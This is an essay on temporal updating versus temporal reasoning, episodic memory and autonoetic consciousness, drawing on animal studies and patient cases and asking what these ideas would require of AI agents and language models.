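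Some animals may get by without representing a "now". *Thinking in and about time* (Hoerl and McCormack, 2018) distinguishes temporal updating from temporal reasoning. An animal that only updates has a model of its current surroundings, which it revises when something changes, keeping no record that things were once different. A creature that reasons about time also models other times. It can represent an event as happening once, at a particular time, and it can put events in order and place them in the past, present or future.

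Hoerl and McCormack (2019), in *Temporal updating, temporal reasoning, and the domain of time*, illustrate the difference between updating and reasoning with a dog that buries a bone and later digs it up. If the dog only updates, its model of the world now has a bone in that spot, so it digs there. To explain the digging as temporal reasoning, we have to assume the dog believes both that it buried a bone there in the past and that buried bones stay where they are.

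The same approach can explain more impressive behavior. In a 1998 experiment by Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson, scrub jays stored peanuts and their preferred food, worms. Birds that had learned that worms go bad within 124 hours searched for worms after 4 hours but for peanuts after 124, as if they remembered when they had stored each food. Hoerl and McCormack reply that an internal timer could remove the edible worms from a bird's model of the present once enough time has passed, so the bird would not have to represent the day it stored them.

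In a study of ravens, the birds chose a stone that could open a box of food, although they would not see the box again for 15 minutes. Hoerl and McCormack similarly suggest that a raven could simply think of the box as existing somewhere now. The researchers who ran the study object that the ravens chose the stone less often when they had to wait for the box. Hoerl and McCormack answer that the birds may have learned to value the stone less when the reward comes late, without representing a future time. They accept that their account of animals will remain controversial.

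An animal that only updates its model of the world has a present but does not represent it as the present. Its model stays current as long as new information arrives, and the animal cannot be wrong about the year because the model contains no years. A language model is in nearly the opposite position, since it has learned the dates of events across many centuries but needs someone or something to supply the current date.

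Hoerl and McCormack also propose that mistakes when news arrives out of order are a behavioral sign that an animal is updating without reasoning. An AI agent can have the same limitation. Suppose it stores one status for each parcel and replaces it whenever a message comes in. On Monday it learns that a parcel has arrived. On Tuesday it receives a delayed message that the parcel left the warehouse last week, and it changes the status back to "in transit". An agent that compares the dates of the two events would keep the status as "arrived".

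Agents with dated memories can pass this test and use tense correctly, so some of them meet the description of temporal reasoning. But some agents wrote that an appointment had passed and then advised the user on how to prepare for it. If having a past requires a "now", a machine would need a present that moves forward and consistently affects how it treats events. The date itself could be wrong, so a chatbot that incorrectly states that it is 2024 and plans accordingly does better in this respect than one that states the right date and ignores it.

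### Simulation and the feeling of pastness

In a passage that Hoerl and McCormack quote, the psychologist Donna Addis writes that "time" and "travel" may not be essential features of the system behind mental time travel. According to Addis, the system's basic function is to simulate experience, whether past, present or future.

De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, reviews evidence that fits this view. Hassabis and colleagues found in 2007 that five patients with damage to the hippocampus were poor at imagining new experiences, whether the experience was set in the future, in the present or at no particular time. Healthy people can also imagine how a past event might have turned out differently. These thoughts are not about the future or about anything that happened, but people report much the same qualities of experience as when they imagine the future.

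A simulated scene does not by itself show when it takes place. Klein and Steindam point out that a person can imagine a camping trip without placing it in time. Something else must make one scene seem like a memory and another like a plan.

One proposal is that when a scene comes to mind easily, people take the feeling of ease as a sign that they have experienced it before. In support of this, researchers have changed what people judge they remember by making information easier or harder to process.

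Hoerl and McCormack object that such a feeling of ease can suggest the past only to someone who already has an idea of the past. To anyone else, it could mean that the scene is simple or that they have imagined it often. On Tulving's view, people get their understanding of the past from remembering, so remembering cannot depend on a feeling that presupposes that understanding.

A supporter of the simulation view could answer that K.C. and D.B. explained the past sensibly although neither could relive it. But both had remembered normally before they became ill or injured, and may have acquired the idea of the past then. People who never had episodic memory would provide a better test. Klein notes that some patients who lacked it from birth have learned dated facts about their own lives without any feeling of reliving the events. These cases show that people can learn dates without remembering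 events, but they don't show where people get the idea of the past, a question Hoerl and McCormack leave open.

Klein takes nearly the opposite view from Addis. He argues that people can project themselves into their own future through autonoetic awareness, the sense of oneself as existing through time, rather than through episodic memory as such. Planning tomorrow may require information about the past, but Klein sees no reason why it should require the feeling of reliving the past, since facts could provide the same information.

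Klein and two colleagues asked people to judge a list of objects, such as matches and a television. One group judged whether they had taken each object on a past camping trip, another whether people usually take it camping, and a third whether they would take it on a future trip. The group planning a future trip later recalled more objects than the other two, which recalled similar numbers. Planning therefore involves more than remembering, but Klein acknowledges that it could still depend on memory.

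Klein's main evidence comes from patients. R.B. made detailed plans even while his memories seemed to belong to someone else. Zasetsky, a Russian soldier who suffered a severe brain injury in the Second World War, lost his episodic memory but set himself goals and worked hard to recover. H.M. still knew a lot about his early life but could not imagine what he should be doing next. Klein concludes that R.B. and Zasetsky still had autonoetic awareness of the future and that H.M. did not.

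This reasoning is partly circular. Klein infers that R.B. and Zasetsky had autonoetic awareness largely because they could plan, which is the ability that autonoetic awareness is supposed to explain. R.B. said he coped by making a list of "Things To Do", which a person could write using only known time. De Brigard warns that nobody has published a thorough clinical assessment of R.B., and nobody tested H.M.'s autonoetic awareness.

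On Addis's view, a machine would need to simulate experiences. If the proposal about ease is right, it would also need a signal from its own processing to help it tell remembered scenes from invented ones. Language models can already describe a scene set in any year. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) goes further by treating a model's internal representations as a map of historical time that one can move through, and it borrows the phrase "mental time travel". But a person's mental time travel covers only their own life. As Trakas notes, someone born after the First World War can imagine it but cannot relive it.

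Klein's view sets a different requirement, that a machine be aware of a future as its own. Scheduling a meeting for next Thursday isn't enough to meet this requirement, because an agent can do it using only dates.

### Is autonoetic consciousness a valid concept?

De Brigard argues that researchers should stop treating autonoetic consciousness as a requirement for episodic memory, because the concept is not scientifically valid. Tulving held that autonoetic consciousness makes remembering different from imagining, but also that people need it to imagine their own future. If it is present in both, it cannot distinguish them, unless imagining one's future doesn't count as imagining.

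De Brigard also presents evidence that people can have episodic memory without it. People with aphantasia, who have little or no mental imagery, report much less vivid memories than other people do, but they are about as accurate on many memory tests. Children as young as 20 months can remember a sequence of actions for up to a year, although Tulving thought that children under four did not yet have a working episodic memory. Reclassifying all of these as semantic memories would make semantic memory cover particular events as well as general facts, which would remove the reason for the original distinction.

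Autonoetic consciousness is also hard to measure, because the standard method relies on whether people say they "remember" or just "know" an item. Sharda Umanath and Jennifer Coane found that only memory experts used the two words roughly as Tulving intended. In a 2024 study by Zaman and colleagues, people recalled events from their lives and answered questions about the experience. Their "remember" and "know" answers did not group statistically with their answers about re-experiencing the event or traveling back in time, although they should have if all of these measured autonoetic consciousness.

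One reply is that an experience can be real even if the questionnaire about it is poor. De Brigard agrees that most people experience many of their memories vividly and as their own. But he denies that a memory must have these qualities to be episodic, or that the qualities belong to a special kind of consciousness.

Another reply is that there could be two kinds of episodic memory, one with autonoetic consciousness and one without. De Brigard answers that autonoetic consciousness would then no longer separate episodic from semantic memory, which was its purpose. That is a serious problem for classifying memories, but it matters less for the question of who is aware of subjective time, because someone can have that awareness even if it accompanies only some of their memories.

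Chronesthesia has a similar measurement problem, since the brain-imaging study of imagined walks also relied on the participants' own ratings.

De Brigard proposes that each memory combines many components, such as place, order, sights, emotions and smells, rather than involving a single kind of consciousness. Each component has its own strength, and only those above a certain threshold reach awareness. A memory might therefore include information about when things happened without the person being aware of it, or be vivid in every respect except time.

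Luo and Liu (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Autonoetic Consciousness*, agree that Tulving's concept failed but want to rebuild it because a sense of oneself as extended through time matters in practice. They redefine autonoetic consciousness as reflective awareness in which people deliberately think about their own mental states (explicit metacognition) to support their sense of personal identity. Episodic memory may contribute to this reflection but does not have to.

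R.B. seems to fit the new definition. He reasoned that the scenes from college must be his and so preserved a continuous life story without feeling that he owned it. But Tulving and Klein both held that autonoetic awareness comes without inference, so the new definition has moved far from theirs. Luo and Liu may have identified something useful, but it is closer to known time than to what Tulving meant.

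Their version would require a machine to examine its own states and use what it finds to keep track of itself as the same system over time. Knowing the date would help a little, but knowing what it had done and how it had changed would help more.

De Brigard treats the question of whether an artificial agent has episodic memory as a question about whether its memory works the same way as a person's. Whether retrieving a memory feels like anything to the agent is a separate question. Tulving was less optimistic about the first question in 1983. In a table comparing semantic and episodic memory, he rated the application of semantic memory to artificial intelligence as "excellent" and that of episodic memory as "questionable".

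### How AI researchers use these ideas

A search found only a few papers from 2025 and 2026 that apply these ideas to AI agents, and several of them use the vocabulary without the emphasis on awareness. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) traces agents' "episodic" memory to Tulving's 1972 distinction and describes it as memory indexed by time and context. In practice, this memory is usually a log of past interactions. A log can satisfy the "what, where, when" definition, which Hoerl and McCormack consider a misreading of Tulving.

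Two papers set a standard that a log alone does not meet. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes testing agents for temporal continuity: whether an agent stands by what it asserts until new information changes the situation, and whether it notices when new information contradicts what it asserted. The paper adds that keeping commitments depends on memory tied to some structure that represents the self, which current agents tend to lack across long sessions.

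*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that an agent with real continuity would have to track how its choices led to outcomes and revise its view of itself accordingly. It also discusses a more demanding argument by Incao, Sciutti and Gallagher (2025), who hold that a continuous self is founded on a more basic continuity than memory. In their view, this continuity comes from sensing and moving the body, as people retain what has just happened and anticipate what is about to happen from moment to moment. If this is right, adding a memory store to a language model cannot give it a continuous self, even if the memories are accurately dated. Someone who thinks the organization of memory matters more than its bodily basis would reject that conclusion.

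Other AI researchers use "subjective" in a weaker sense. Li and colleagues write that language models establish a "subjective temporal reference point", their name for the year that emerged from each model's similarity ratings. They attribute this partly to patterns in human writing. A model could have such a point without being aware of any past or future.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) examines whether language models have anything like the human sense of duration. It suggests that the number of tokens in a text could be a rough measure of elapsed time, because longer messages usually take people longer to communicate. Sensing duration is different from knowing the date or mental time travel. A person can judge that ten minutes have passed without knowing what year it is or reliving anything.

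### Why behavior may not reveal experience

Behavior can show whether a system puts events in the right order, updates what it treats as the present, or acts on the fact that an appointment has passed. It is a poorer guide to whether the system experiences any of this. Without his comments about ownership, R.B.'s descriptions of college would read like ordinary memories. Accuracy on a memory test does not reveal that a person has aphantasia. Researchers learned about these differences because people described them.

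Scrub jays cannot describe their experiences. Hoerl and McCormack therefore warn that if mental time travel is entirely a matter of conscious awareness, no experiment can settle whether animals can do it. Their distinction between updating and reasoning gives researchers something to test, but it does not answer the question about awareness.

A chatbot can describe its experience of time at length, but the description may reveal little. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude to play an AI evoking "the exotic temporality of its experience" and encouraged it to be poetic. Claude compared human time to a river and contrasted it with its own. The paper observes that such responses tend to use images of light and reflection, such as mirrors and pools, to describe a series of separate moments, each complete. It cautions that readers need not take these responses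 as authentic expressions of an inner life.

Claude had been asked for something exotic, and a different request might well have produced a description of time as flowing. Even an unprompted description would be hard to interpret, because language models learn from a vast amount of writing about what remembering is like. R.B.'s testimony was informative partly because it was so unlike what people usually say about their memories. A similar report from a machine would be stronger evidence if the machine had been trained on text that contained no descriptions of remembering.
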